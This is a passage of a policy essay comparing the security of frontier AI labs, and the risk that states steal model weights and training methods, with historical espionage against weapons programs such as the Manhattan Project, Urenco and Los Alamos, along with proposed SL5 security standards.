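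The group took files on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. One was the F-35's flight test plan, which Lockheed Martin's engineers had spent nearly 60,000 hours preparing. The Register (2014) reported that the hackers boasted of taking 630,000 files on the C-17 alone, about 65 gigabytes. Prosecutors also cited one officer's claim that the group had 85,000. Both figures come from the hackers, who wanted to impress others, so the true number is unknown.

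To protect these files, Lockheed Martin required employees to log in with their own credentials, controlled entry to its buildings, and bound staff and partner firms by confidentiality agreements. But the F-35 involved many companies, and a document could be stolen from any partner that held it. A presentation on the F-22's missile launcher belonged to a smaller supplier, EDO. Prosecutors admitted that they did not know which company had lost some of the stolen files. According to an extract from Jim Sciutto's book *The Shadow War* published by OODA Loop, the intruders were inside Boeing's network for three years before anyone discovered them.

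Canadian police arrested Su in June 2014 at the FBI's request. He gave up his fight against extradition and pleaded guilty. Prosecutors asked for 57 months in prison and his lawyers asked for 30. The judge gave him 46, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*.

Prosecutors described the aircraft files as trade secrets and export-controlled data, and did not charge Su with taking classified information. The full rules of the industrial security program apply only to classified information. In 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics, but that the most sensitive material was on computers without an internet connection. As far as the public record shows, state rules worked fairly well where they applied in full, but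 thieves took valuable data that fell just outside them.

The case of Gregory Justice, an engineer at another cleared contractor, shows the same gap with an insider. He had worked on satellites since 2000, many of them military, but the company never gave him access to classified data. On 9 and 10 July 2015 he completed training on trade secrets and information security. That November the company's monitoring showed that he had plugged in a USB device with five folders named after folders of satellite drawings. The folders on the device were dated later in July, according to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016).

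Justice was short of money, as he had his wife's medical bills to pay and was sending cash to a woman he knew only as "Chay". In early 2016 he began meeting an undercover FBI agent he took for a Russian intelligence officer, and sold him satellite files for $500 or $1,000 at a time. He later pleaded guilty and got five years in prison. The company's monitoring found the USB device, but the FBI made the case with its undercover agent and court-ordered recordings. An AI lab would also depend on the FBI to build a case like this.

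### A. Q. Khan in the Netherlands

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who later ran his country's uranium enrichment program, joined the Physical Dynamics Research Laboratory in Amsterdam, known by its Dutch initials FDO. FDO belonged to a private engineering group, Verenigde Machinefabrieken, and did research as a subcontractor for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had founded Urenco to enrich uranium with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate its isotopes. Khan is often mistakenly described as a former Urenco employee.

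The Dutch authorities gave Khan only a limited clearance, which did not cover the most sensitive designs. His employer largely ignored the limit. Within days of starting work, Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo, which he had no clearance to enter. In the autumn of 1974 he spent sixteen days there helping to translate German documents on the newest centrifuge, because he knew the language and the work was urgent. When a colleague saw him taking notes in a foreign script, Khan reportedly said he was writing a letter home.

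Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared an office with Khan, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's house and warned his superiors, who did not act. In October 1975, after officials grew suspicious, FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work. Two months later he left for Pakistan, taking knowledge of the designs and the parts suppliers. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had never properly received the summons. Ruud Lubbers, who was the economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him. If so, the US government put its intelligence interests ahead of a company's secrets, as it did when it let Hall go free.

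Khan got access without breaking in, because FDO, a private employer several steps removed from the government, overrode the state's security rules whenever it was useful to have him translate. A foreigner with a limited clearance could have worked there safely if somebody had enforced the limit.

### The American weapons laboratories in the 1990s

By the 1990s Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia had fences, armed guards, cleared staff and separate classified computers. In May 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox published its conclusion that China had stolen classified information about seven American nuclear warheads, including the W-88, the most modern. The committee also judged that counterintelligence at the laboratories did not meet even minimal standards.

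A month later a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. The panel found that officials had been warning the Department of Energy about the laboratories' security for some twenty years, and that the department had started reforms and dropped them. Responsibility for security was spread across a large bureaucracy, so nobody was clearly accountable for it. In one case, staff took years to fix a doorknob that had stuck in the open position, leaving classified material within reach. The panel thought the department could not reform itself, and Congress responded by creating a partly independent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, to run the weapons laboratories.

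Rudman's panel was much more cautious than Cox's committee about what China had taken. It complained that "possible damage has been minted as probable disaster". American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, but they did not know whether it had any blueprints. They also struggled to find the source of the leak. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said that a description of the W-88 had gone to 548 addresses in government and industry, but the FBI had spent years looking mainly at one man at one laboratory.

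The FBI never showed that Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos computer scientist with a Q clearance, had given China anything, but it found that he had moved files used in warhead design from the classified network to an unprotected one and copied many of them onto portable tapes. Los Alamos had separated the two networks, but nothing stopped a trusted employee from carrying data across. Lee spent about nine months in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to one of 59 charges, and the judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

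The government owned the weapons laboratories and set their security rules, but enforcement was weak. State ownership and strict rules did not make up for managers who treated security as somebody else's job.

### The closest match for a lab

A frontier lab most resembles the unclassified side of Boeing or Lockheed Martin in the Su Bin case. The companies guarded valuable secrets with logins, building access controls and contracts, roughly as a lab guards its code, and shared them with partners and suppliers whose security they did not control. The thieves were state officers who worked over a network from abroad and needed a guide who understood the industry.

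FDO is a better model for the danger from insiders. Like an AI lab, it hired internationally, valued getting the work done and let a useful employee see more than he should have. OpenAI employees also say that managers did not act on their security warnings, as happened to Veerman at FDO.

Boeing and Lockheed Martin still had advantages that an AI lab lacks. They could put their most sensitive work on classified networks, they had cleared staff who could receive intelligence about foreign hackers, and their main customer could demand better security as a condition of the next contract. Many Anthropic and OpenAI customers care about the safety of their own data, but few have reason to ask how well the companies protect their model weights.

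Labs' security has improved, though outsiders can only estimate by how much. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3, RAND's standard for resisting criminal groups and insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, published after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how AI could help hackers, puts the frontier companies at roughly that level. Neither judgement is based on a public audit, and SL3 is not meant to stop an operation like the one against Boeing.

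### What would bring a lab under state rules

Even if a lab finds a sponsor and gets a facility clearance, its own models normally stay outside state security rules. Under the executive order that governs classification, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. A model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers normally does not qualify. OpenAI can therefore do secret work for the Pentagon in cleared offices while the weights of its best model stay under the company's own rules. The main exception to the order's limit is nuclear weapons data.

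Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wants a classification system that treats the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff would need security clearances, and the government would audit data centres. Models of intermediate risk would face mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and new training methods. Low-risk models would stay almost unregulated. Such a system would need an act of Congress. Arnold has written at length about the harm excessive government secrecy does, and he does not think a full Manhattan Project is necessary.

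A state can also impose its rules on a private owner through licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the private companies that run American nuclear power stations to screen staff and post armed guards as a condition of operating, but it doesn't make the whole plant a classified site. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo cites the commission's rules as a precedent for giving labs more legal room to screen their employees. Belfield suggests that governments could withhold chips from labs that refuse the rules, since training a frontier model requires a great many chips.

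#### The draft standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what a lab would have to change. They work for a non-profit task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. About 100 specialists contributed, including security engineers from frontier labs. The first draft mainly covers what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, because a company cannot add these in a crisis.

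Much of the draft comes from the rules for rooms where American agencies handle their most secret intelligence. It requires all work on protected models to take place inside sealed zones with soundproof walls, no windows where safety codes allow, no wireless devices, and shielding against radio signals that might reveal what a computer is doing. Staff enter through a double set of interlocking doors. Only people at the highest level of trust may go in without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

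The network inside these zones has no outside connection. The weights are kept on it in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where computers run only code that staff have tested and signed. Researchers may not write and run code interactively there. Experiments, including those designed by AI models, run elsewhere on the closed network. A data limit on each enclave makes it physically impossible to send a large file out quickly, so anyone who needs to move weights must carry them on an encrypted disk.

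This rule would be awkward for a company that trains one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues admit that it may make such training infeasible. One idea they call speculative is for the sites to exchange disks once a day. They would drop the restriction if someone showed that long-distance connections could be secured against a state.

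Chips are a harder problem because a lab cannot fix them itself. The standard requires AI chips that prevent the host computer from accessing their memory, encrypt the traffic between them and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's current Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor for this protection, and their makers do not guarantee protection against someone with physical access to the hardware. Security features have to be designed into a chip years before production, so labs would need to negotiate with chip makers well before they need the chips.

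The standard's staff rules have five levels, from ordinary employees to a few custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire. From the third level up, staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth level adds advance notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions on what someone does after leaving. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, far more often than the government used to reinvestigate its own cleared staff.

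A company's own security chief would certify that its sites meet these rules, whereas a government official would certify a comparable room for secret intelligence. The standard copies the state's rules but leaves their enforcement to the company, which was the weak point at FDO. Thiergart and colleagues list self-certification as an open question, and they doubt that private vetting will be enough without government help. The record of the weapons laboratories in the 1990s also suggests that even a government department with full powers can neglect its own rules for decades.

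These measures would have worked better against some of the old cases than others. A network with no outside connection would have kept out the officers who stole from Boeing, and the limits on copying would have made Lee's transfers much harder. The escort rule would have hindered Khan, but it would not have protected the documents he was told to translate.

#### A national sprint

Nevo doubts that companies will build all this on their own. A hidden weakness that a foreign state planted in a model to exploit during a war would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime. A lab that pays for much better security than its rivals also falls behind them. Gekker and colleagues also want public money for security measures that a single company cannot justify commercially. Several of them work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to labs, and they disclose that they could profit.

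Nevo proposes a national program lasting two or three years, coordinated by the White House. It would begin with a study of whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, move on to small pilot sites that run finished models, and end with full-scale centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the centres and private partners would operate them, as at the national laboratories, an arrangement Los Alamos has had since 1943. The program would also include rewriting insecure software automatically, tracing the origin of every component in an AI system, and quarterly mock attacks by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA.

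The cost is large but not out of proportion to what labs already spend. Fifty billion dollars, a figure in Nevo's range, would be about 6 percent of what Anthropic has committed to purchases and leases. According to MATS, a research training program, the Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force is already building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists prototypes for protecting whole clusters of chips and proposals for joint research with agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm.

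#### Models at the national laboratories

AI companies already work inside the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research, and Congress has given the Department of Energy $150 million to develop AI models with industry, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. The companies get access to scientific data that exists nowhere else, and the laboratories get models for tasks such as studying the ageing nuclear stockpile.

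Putting a copy of a private model under state rules leaves the other copies where they were, and it may also create new weak points. The classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the surrounding research runs on more open computers and on services shared with universities and companies. CSIS warns that a thief stealing a company's AI secrets could also pick up sensitive nuclear information. The US government might see such an intrusion as preparation for an attack on its nuclear forces. That possibility could deter some states from attempting a theft, but it could also turn an ordinary theft into a dangerous crisis.

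### The price of the rules

The United States tightened security at its weapons laboratories after 1999, which provides some evidence about the costs that critics predict. The Department of Energy introduced polygraph tests for many laboratory employees, and scientists protested. Asian American academic groups, angry at the treatment of Wen Ho Lee, called for a boycott of jobs at the laboratories. The National Research Council studied the polygraph at the department's request and concluded in 2002 that it was not accurate enough for screening employees. An AI lab would probably lose more people than Los Alamos did, because its researchers could move to rival labs.

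Defenders of strict rules answer that few people would face the toughest ones. Under the draft standard, only custodians at the fifth level may enter the sealed zones without an escort, and many employees would stay at the lowest levels. Foreign staff would not automatically lose their jobs either. Even the government's system can let a non-citizen with rare skills see some classified information, and the draft's levels do not depend on citizenship. But the draft leaves unresolved how to screen foreigners to an equal standard and how much monitoring California law allows, so a researcher in San Francisco can't yet tell what the rules would mean for them.

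State security rules would also slow research. In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos stopped nearly all work at the laboratory after two disks of classified data appeared to be missing. Parts of the laboratory stayed closed for months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had issued bar codes for them anyway. Estimates of the cost ran from about $120 million to $370 million. If a frontier AI lab halted for months, its rivals would get at least one generation of models ahead.

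Nevo replies that labs can prepare for SL5 without adopting it yet. If the buildings, chips and vetting systems are ready, a company can keep working at its normal speed and move to strict rules only when a model becomes important enough. Thiergart and colleagues' six-month target rests on the same idea. This approach answers most of the objection about speed, but a thief who copies the weights before the switch keeps them. A chief executive who decides when to switch while racing two competitors also has a strong incentive to wait. The plan would be stronger if the trigger were set in advance and someone outside the company enforced it.

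Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when something is wrong. In December 1949 the Hanford plant, which General Electric then ran for the government, deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. People living downwind learned of the release only in 1986, when the Department of Energy published old records. Much of what the public knows about weak security and rushed testing at OpenAI comes from employees who spoke to reporters. If those matters were classified, employees could go to prison for disclosing them.

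Cleared inspectors and congressional committees can look at secret work. Officials with such access exposed failings at the weapons laboratories in 1999, but they had been giving warnings for twenty years. A narrower rule would keep the weights and training methods secret but require labs to publish what their models can do and how they fail. Arnold's scheme would do something like this for models of intermediate risk, and would rely on the state to check the most dangerous ones.

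Information also tends to stay secret after the reasons for secrecy are gone. American agencies must review most classified records after 25 years, but nuclear weapons data has no automatic release date. AI methods lose their value much faster than bomb designs. A training method that a government classified in 2027 could be obsolete by 2032, and discussing it could still be a crime.

A company may keep a trade secret for as long as it can, and nobody can use freedom-of-information law to request its files. State secrets at least have officials whose job is to review them. Congress could have any new law end protection for an AI method after, say, three years unless an agency gave a reason to renew it.

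## Whether weapons precedents understate or overstate the labs' exposure

Many of the people who want government vetting, sealed buildings or new secrecy laws for AI labs argue from the history of weapons programs. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Weapons programs guarded their secrets better than AI labs do.
2. Foreign states stole those secrets anyway.
3. Foreign states want the labs' secrets just as badly.
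4. So the labs are at least as exposed as the weapons programs were.

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known warning about lab security in 2024, after OpenAI had fired him. He argued that within a few years a lab's secrets would deserve the same protection as the blueprints of America's newest bomber, but that the labs were guarding them like ordinary office software. He predicted the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, claimed that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs already. The brothers, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than a hundred people, including lab employees and former intelligence officers. Arnold, who wants military-grade rules for the most dangerous models, compares the labs to private nuclear facilities and thinks companies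 left to defend themselves against a state will fail.

The three works agree partly because they draw on one another. Harris and Harris cite Aschenbrenner's essay, and Arnold takes much of his evidence about weaknesses inside the labs from Harris and Harris. Much of that evidence comes from unnamed people, so outsiders cannot check it.

### Testing the premises

Weapons programs had better protection than the labs in several ways, but the gap is smaller than a comparison of the written rules suggests. The programs vetted their staff, received warnings from intelligence agencies and could threaten a spy with execution. But they often failed to use these protections. The Americans never investigated Fuchs, and Khan's employer ignored the limits on his clearance. A lab can also log every file an employee opens, which Groves could not do. The labs have tightened their rules since Aschenbrenner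 wrote. Harris and Harris, who are among their harshest critics, accept that most labs had improved somewhat by April 2025.

Aschenbrenner himself noted that quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street have kept their advantage for years, even though people told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough of such a firm's methods to wipe out its profits. So a private company can protect small, valuable secrets from its rivals without state security rules. But intelligence services have little reason to steal a trading strategy, so this example doesn't show that a company could keep secrets from a state.

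The Soviet Union penetrated the Manhattan Project, but the same security kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan. The Soviet Union had sympathisers on the staff and could find them through the local Communist Party, while the Axis powers had neither advantage. The history therefore supports a narrower claim, that strict security tends to fail against a state that can recruit insiders. The famous cases are also mostly failures, because historians have less to write about when a secret is kept.

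Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, suggested a different precedent in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). He expected the next five years for AI companies to look like the previous five for chip makers, when hackers kept breaching even the firms that took security seriously. Chip makers resemble AI labs more than a bomb project does, since they are private, hire internationally and sell their products. But the chip industry's record is much harder to study, because companies rarely publish what they have lost.

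Foreign interest in the labs is easy to show. The distillation campaigns are one sign of it, although the American agencies that accused six Chinese companies did not claim that Beijing directed the campaigns. Arnold cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence investigation every twelve hours. That figure covers every industry and counts investigations rather than thefts. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the full price of Abdulrahman Alfozan's bond. The Saudi government evidently cared about his case, but a consulate might do this for any citizen in trouble.

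It is much harder to show that states want AI secrets as badly as the Soviet Union wanted the bomb. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of the Soviet bomb project. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese government was probably not yet convinced that AI mattered this much, and so had not yet made its most extreme efforts. Even the most capable states save their largest operations for a few top priorities, and the public does not know whether any state counts a lab's weights among them.

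The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because exposure also depends on how easily a thief can try again and how much a successful theft is worth. A lab's secrets differ from a bomb project's in both respects, and some of these differences increase the labs' exposure while others reduce it.

### A theft that pays at once

Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to his courier in June 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until August 1949. In between, it had to build reactors and separation plants. Its scientists also checked the stolen data laboriously, because they feared a trick and had reason to think they would be killed if the test failed. The historian David Holloway estimated that without intelligence from abroad the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so by his estimate spying saved two or three years. Michael Gordin thinks the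 checking may have used up whatever time the stolen data saved, though the data did spare the Soviets much uncertainty.

Someone who steals a model's weights can test them in an afternoon by asking the model questions. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief who steals a chip maker's secrets still needs the resources to build the hardware, but one who steals AI code can repurpose it quickly. Harris and Harris add that the thief can improve the stolen model with the money it would have spent on training. A lab that had been well ahead could then fall behind.

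A thief with the weights can also use the model unmonitored. Anthropic could cut off the Russian operators using Claude, since they were its customers, but it could not shut down a stolen copy. According to Gekker and colleagues, many of a model's safeguards are part of the weights or closely tied to them, so a thief can try to remove them with further training.

The thief's chips limit what a stolen model can do. With a few hundred chips, a thief could run some copies for hackers or weapons designers, but could not serve millions of customers or use the model across a whole economy. Harris and Harris therefore want the United States to keep a large lead in the computing used to run models, so that it can get more out of the same weights than a thief could.

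A state can also try to steal from a lab far more often than the Soviet Union could from Los Alamos, because its hackers can work from abroad. More people and firms have access, including cloud companies and the vendor of the lab's messaging service. Researchers' tools pose a risk that physicists' slide rules did not, because AI coding assistants could, as Harris and Harris point out, carry an attack into a lab's software.

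### The chance of a spy with access

Labs can limit the number of people who have access to a secret, which lowers the chance that one of them is a spy. Suppose each person with access has the same chance *r* of being a spy, independently of the others. The chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one spy is then 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *r* is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 5 percent for 50 people, 39 percent for 500 and 86 percent for 2,000.

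Aschenbrenner thought that thousands of people at a lab had access to the most important secrets, but only dozens needed to know the details of a particular breakthrough. If he was right, a lab that enforced the Army's need-to-know rule could cut the chance that at least one person with access was a spy from 86 percent to about 5 percent without vetting anyone.

The rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from Guive Assadi, who studied the atomic spies for lessons about AI. He found that fewer than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, so this rate is close to an upper bound for the project as a whole. The true rate across the project was probably much lower. If there were a dozen spies, which is a rough guess, among the 610,000 or so people the project hired, the rate was about 1 in 50,000. At Los Alamos it was higher, with four known spies among a couple of thousand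 people, or roughly 1 in 500. The choice between these rates changes the result enormously:

| People with access | *r* = 1 in 50,000 (whole project, a guess) | *r* = 1 in 1,000 (Assadi's bound) | *r* = 1 in 500 (Los Alamos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 500 | 1% | 39% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 86% | 98% |

A lab resembles Los Alamos in size and in how much its staff know, which is a reason to use the highest rate. But the rate at Los Alamos depended on how many people of that generation sympathised with the Soviet Union and how hard one government worked to reach them. Neither factor tells us much about a company in San Francisco in 2026. The wartime figures also leave out any spies who have never been identified, and a lab has to guard against several states at once. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can estimate the rate at a lab, and the agencies may not know it either.

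The assumption that people spy independently of one another is also doubtful. Hall's first courier was a college friend. Greenglass's wife and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, drew him in, and Rosenberg had also recruited Russell McNutt. Labs hire through friends and former colleagues too, and Harris and Harris complain that labs do so with almost no thought for national security. If spies always came in pairs, a group of 2,000 people would still contain two spies on average at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one would fall from 86 percent to 63 percent. Recruitment through personal networks therefore raises both the chance that a lab has no spies and the chance that it has several.

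The formula also assumes that spies are spread at random, but intelligence services choose their targets. If a lab cut the number of people with access from 500 to 50, a foreign service would concentrate on those 50. If this made each of them ten times as likely to be a spy, the chance of at least one spy in the group would remain about 40 percent. The smaller group would still be safer, because a security team can watch 50 people much more closely than 500.

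A spy on the list may be unable to steal a model's weights if they can use the model only through software that blocks copying. The calculation fits training methods better, because a person who understands a method can describe it to someone else.

### Recruits, stale secrets and open models

In the 1930s and 1940s, educated people in many countries sympathised with the Soviet Union, so it could find volunteers such as Hall and Fuchs without bribing or threatening them. No government has a comparable following today. A state that can't find believers has to pay, frighten or deceive people, and each of these gives the target a reason to report the approach. Assadi expects patriotism to motivate some AI spies, and also mentions the belief, fairly common among programmers, that software should be open to everyone. Someone who held this belief strongly enough might publish a lab's weights online,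 making them available to every state.

AI secrets also lose value much faster than bomb designs. The American design of 1945 would still destroy a city, but a language model from 2023 has little value to anyone trying to compete in 2026. A state that steals one model therefore has to steal the next one too, and each theft gives the lab another chance to notice. When Soviet intelligence lost touch with Fuchs for half a year, it could catch up on most of what it had missed at the next meeting, but a state that lost its source in an AI lab for that long could miss a whole generation of models.

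Some methods stay valuable for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made language models much more useful. A rival that had learned the technique before publication could have used it to improve every model it trained afterwards.

A state can also get a good model without stealing one, because some developers, including DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Most estimates put the best of these open-weight models between a few months and a year behind the best closed ones. A state that steals a closed model therefore gains only that model's advantage over the free ones. The Soviet Union had no such alternative in 1945, when no comparable bomb was freely available.

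Open models still leave an incentive to steal. A gap of a few months can matter greatly in hacking, where one new Claude model succeeded within a day at an attack its predecessor had failed to carry out. No open model matches a system that a lab has judged too dangerous to sell. If the American agencies are right that Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, some open models also owe part of their quality to American models. If labs stopped distillation, theft would become more valuable, because easy theft would probably still reduce their lead.

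### Logs and AI investigators

A modern lab also keeps records that the Army did not have, and AI can help search them. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios in 2024 that insider theft is hard to catch without a camera always watching employees. Software that checks every log comes fairly close to constant watching for work on company computers, but it doesn't cover what an employee does with a personal phone.

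The Alfozan case shows both the value and the limits of such tools. OpenAI says its models helped trace the recorder to him, and investigators could read what he had asked an internal AI tool. But a specialist team found the device by a much older method, searching the conference room for surveillance equipment, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026).

Alfozan allegedly recorded OpenAI meetings throughout September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Prosecutors also say that he had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and had uploaded some of the recordings to Dropbox. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. If the allegations are true, OpenAI found this device within about two days but missed several weeks of earlier recording. AI also made the alleged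 spying easier, because it let one person transcribe and sort more conversations than a Soviet handler could have by hand.

### If progress comes mainly from scale

Assadi's most important argument is that the value of spying depends on how AI improves. Some researchers think current methods can produce very powerful AI if companies train much larger models with more computing power. If they are right, other countries are held back by a lack of hardware and money, which a spy can't supply. But if progress depends on a few abstract insights, a spy could pass them on as easily as the basic idea of implosion.

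He thinks spying would still be of some use even if scale mattered most. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, much of it about engineering, and large training runs also need a lot of detailed engineering. Other knowledge is harder to steal, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which problems are worth working on. A state could acquire that by hiring the researcher, which is often legal.

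Both scale and methods matter, judging by the figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Each year, better algorithms have roughly tripled the effective computing available for training, while the computing used to train the most advanced models has grown about fivefold. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for about 40 percent of the combined growth, though the figure for algorithms stops at 2023, so the split may have changed. A state that stole a full year's improvements in training methods would gain about as much as if it had tripled its supply of chips, which is a large benefit to a country that cannot freely buy the best ones.

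Assadi's argument concerns stolen ideas, and it works differently for weights. If progress comes mainly from scale, the expensive part is the training run that produces the weights. A thief who copies them gets the benefit of an enormous data centre without having to build one. So the more progress depends on scale, the less a state gains by stealing methods and the more it gains by stealing weights.

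Some of Aschenbrenner's critics also doubt that AI is enough like a nuclear weapon for the comparison to work. A bomb is a weapon as soon as it leaves the factory, but most military technology combines products from open industries, such as steel and electricity, with a few secret steps at the end. They expect armies to combine AI with private data and their own tools, which a government can protect without securing the whole industry. This seems a fair description of a model that drafts reports. It fits less well for a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little help, because a thief could use that model against an enemy almost immediately.

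### What silence proves

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. The break-ins and arrest that became public in 2026 have not changed that, since OpenAI and Anthropic say they have seen no sign of anyone taking weights.

Weights have leaked, however. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. In both cases the company had given the model to outsiders, so these leaks show little about how well a lab guards weights on its own computers.

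Harris and Harris make much more serious claims. They report that lab insiders told them foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, but they do not name the models or the states. A former OpenAI researcher also told them about two security flaws that he said went unfixed for months. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights from its servers without anyone noticing. If he is right, someone could have stolen weights at the time, but his account is not evidence that anyone did.

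The lack of a confirmed theft is weaker evidence that none has happened if the public would rarely hear about one. Let *q* be the probability someone assigned to a theft before considering this evidence, and *d* the chance that a theft would have become public by now. The probability after considering it is *q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*). If *q* is 50 percent and four thefts in five would have become public, the probability falls to 17 percent. If only one in five would have, it falls to 44 percent.

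For criminals, the higher figure is more plausible, because they usually need to demand a ransom or find a buyer. For states, the lower figure is more plausible, and even that may be too high. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft, and a lab that does notice may not disclose it. The public learned about the 2023 break-in at OpenAI only the following year, from a newspaper. An intelligence agency that detects a theft may stay silent to protect its sources, and the thief has good reason to keep the model to itself. Fuchs's spying became public more than eight years after it began, Hall's more than fifty, and Seborer's about seventy-five.

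The Chinese companies behind the distillation campaigns probably did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A company with Claude's weights could have produced as many answers as it liked, including the hidden reasoning, without thousands of fraudulent accounts. That doesn't rule out theft by a Chinese intelligence service, which might not share a stolen model with commercial firms for fear of revealing the source.

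The evidence also weakens Harris and Harris's recommendation to assume that the Chinese government knows every American lab's algorithmic secrets and has passed them to Chinese companies. They admit that they have no specific information about which companies received the secrets. The assumption is cautious and may be sensible for planning a defence, but it goes well beyond the evidence as a description of what has happened. The two years covered by Aschenbrenner's prediction about leaks ended in mid-2026, and outsiders still can't tell whether he was right.

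The Alfozan case has produced similar guesses. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses companies' security, said in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". One arrest can't support that number, though it does show that someone could install a recorder in an executive conference room. It is also too early to rule out spying. Prosecutors have told the court that they know of no evidence of it, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), they also objected that the defence was treating their investigation as finished.

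### The answer for each kind of secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for a lab that protects its weights at one security level and its training methods at another. Exposure varies in the same way, and it also depends on who is trying to steal:

| Secret | Criminals | States |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Precedents understate the attempts, but theft is fairly unlikely | Precedents understate the chance of theft and overstate how long it pays |
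| Algorithmic secrets | Precedents understate the risk, because the secrets have private buyers | Precedents fit best, but understate the number of people who know and overstate the lasting harm |
| Business plans | Precedents say little | Precedents understate the chance of theft and overstate the harm |

Weapons programs rarely faced ordinary criminals, so their history offers no precedent for a gang that steals model weights over the internet. But a gang would need many expensive chips to run a leading model, and a model it could not run would be hard to sell before it went out of date. Most criminals can get what they want from an open model or a stolen API key. Criminals also have trouble keeping a success quiet, so the lack of a known case is reassuring.

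Labs are in a much worse position against states. The closest wartime counterpart to weights is plutonium, and no known spy took a useful amount of it from the Manhattan Project. Weapons programs protected their materials far better than their ideas. A lab cannot rely on that record, because a thief can copy weights over a network. The leading labs are probably at about SL3, which RAND did not design to stop an intelligence agency. Bengio and colleagues also doubt that current security would stop sophisticated attackers. Aschenbrenner quoted an unnamed security expert who thought China would still probably get the weights if they were its top priority, even if a private lab did everything it could. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10 percent.

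If a state has made stealing a lab's weights a top priority, theft is more likely than not, and the history of weapons programs makes such a theft look harder than it is. The largest uncertainty is whether any state has done so. A single theft of weights would matter for less time than the loss of a bomb design, unless the model could do something dangerous that no other available model could.

**Algorithmic secrets.** The wartime record is most useful here, because the labs face the problem the Army had with Fuchs, who could give away the secret by describing it. Harris and Harris's sources believe that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient and would take an expert about ten minutes to explain. Labs vet their staff less than the Army did, more of their staff know such secrets, and foreign companies can legally offer them jobs. At least one state has probably obtained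 some of the leading labs' unpublished methods. Each loss usually does less harm than the loss of bomb secrets did, because a method may be obsolete within a year or two and is of little use to a state without enough chips.

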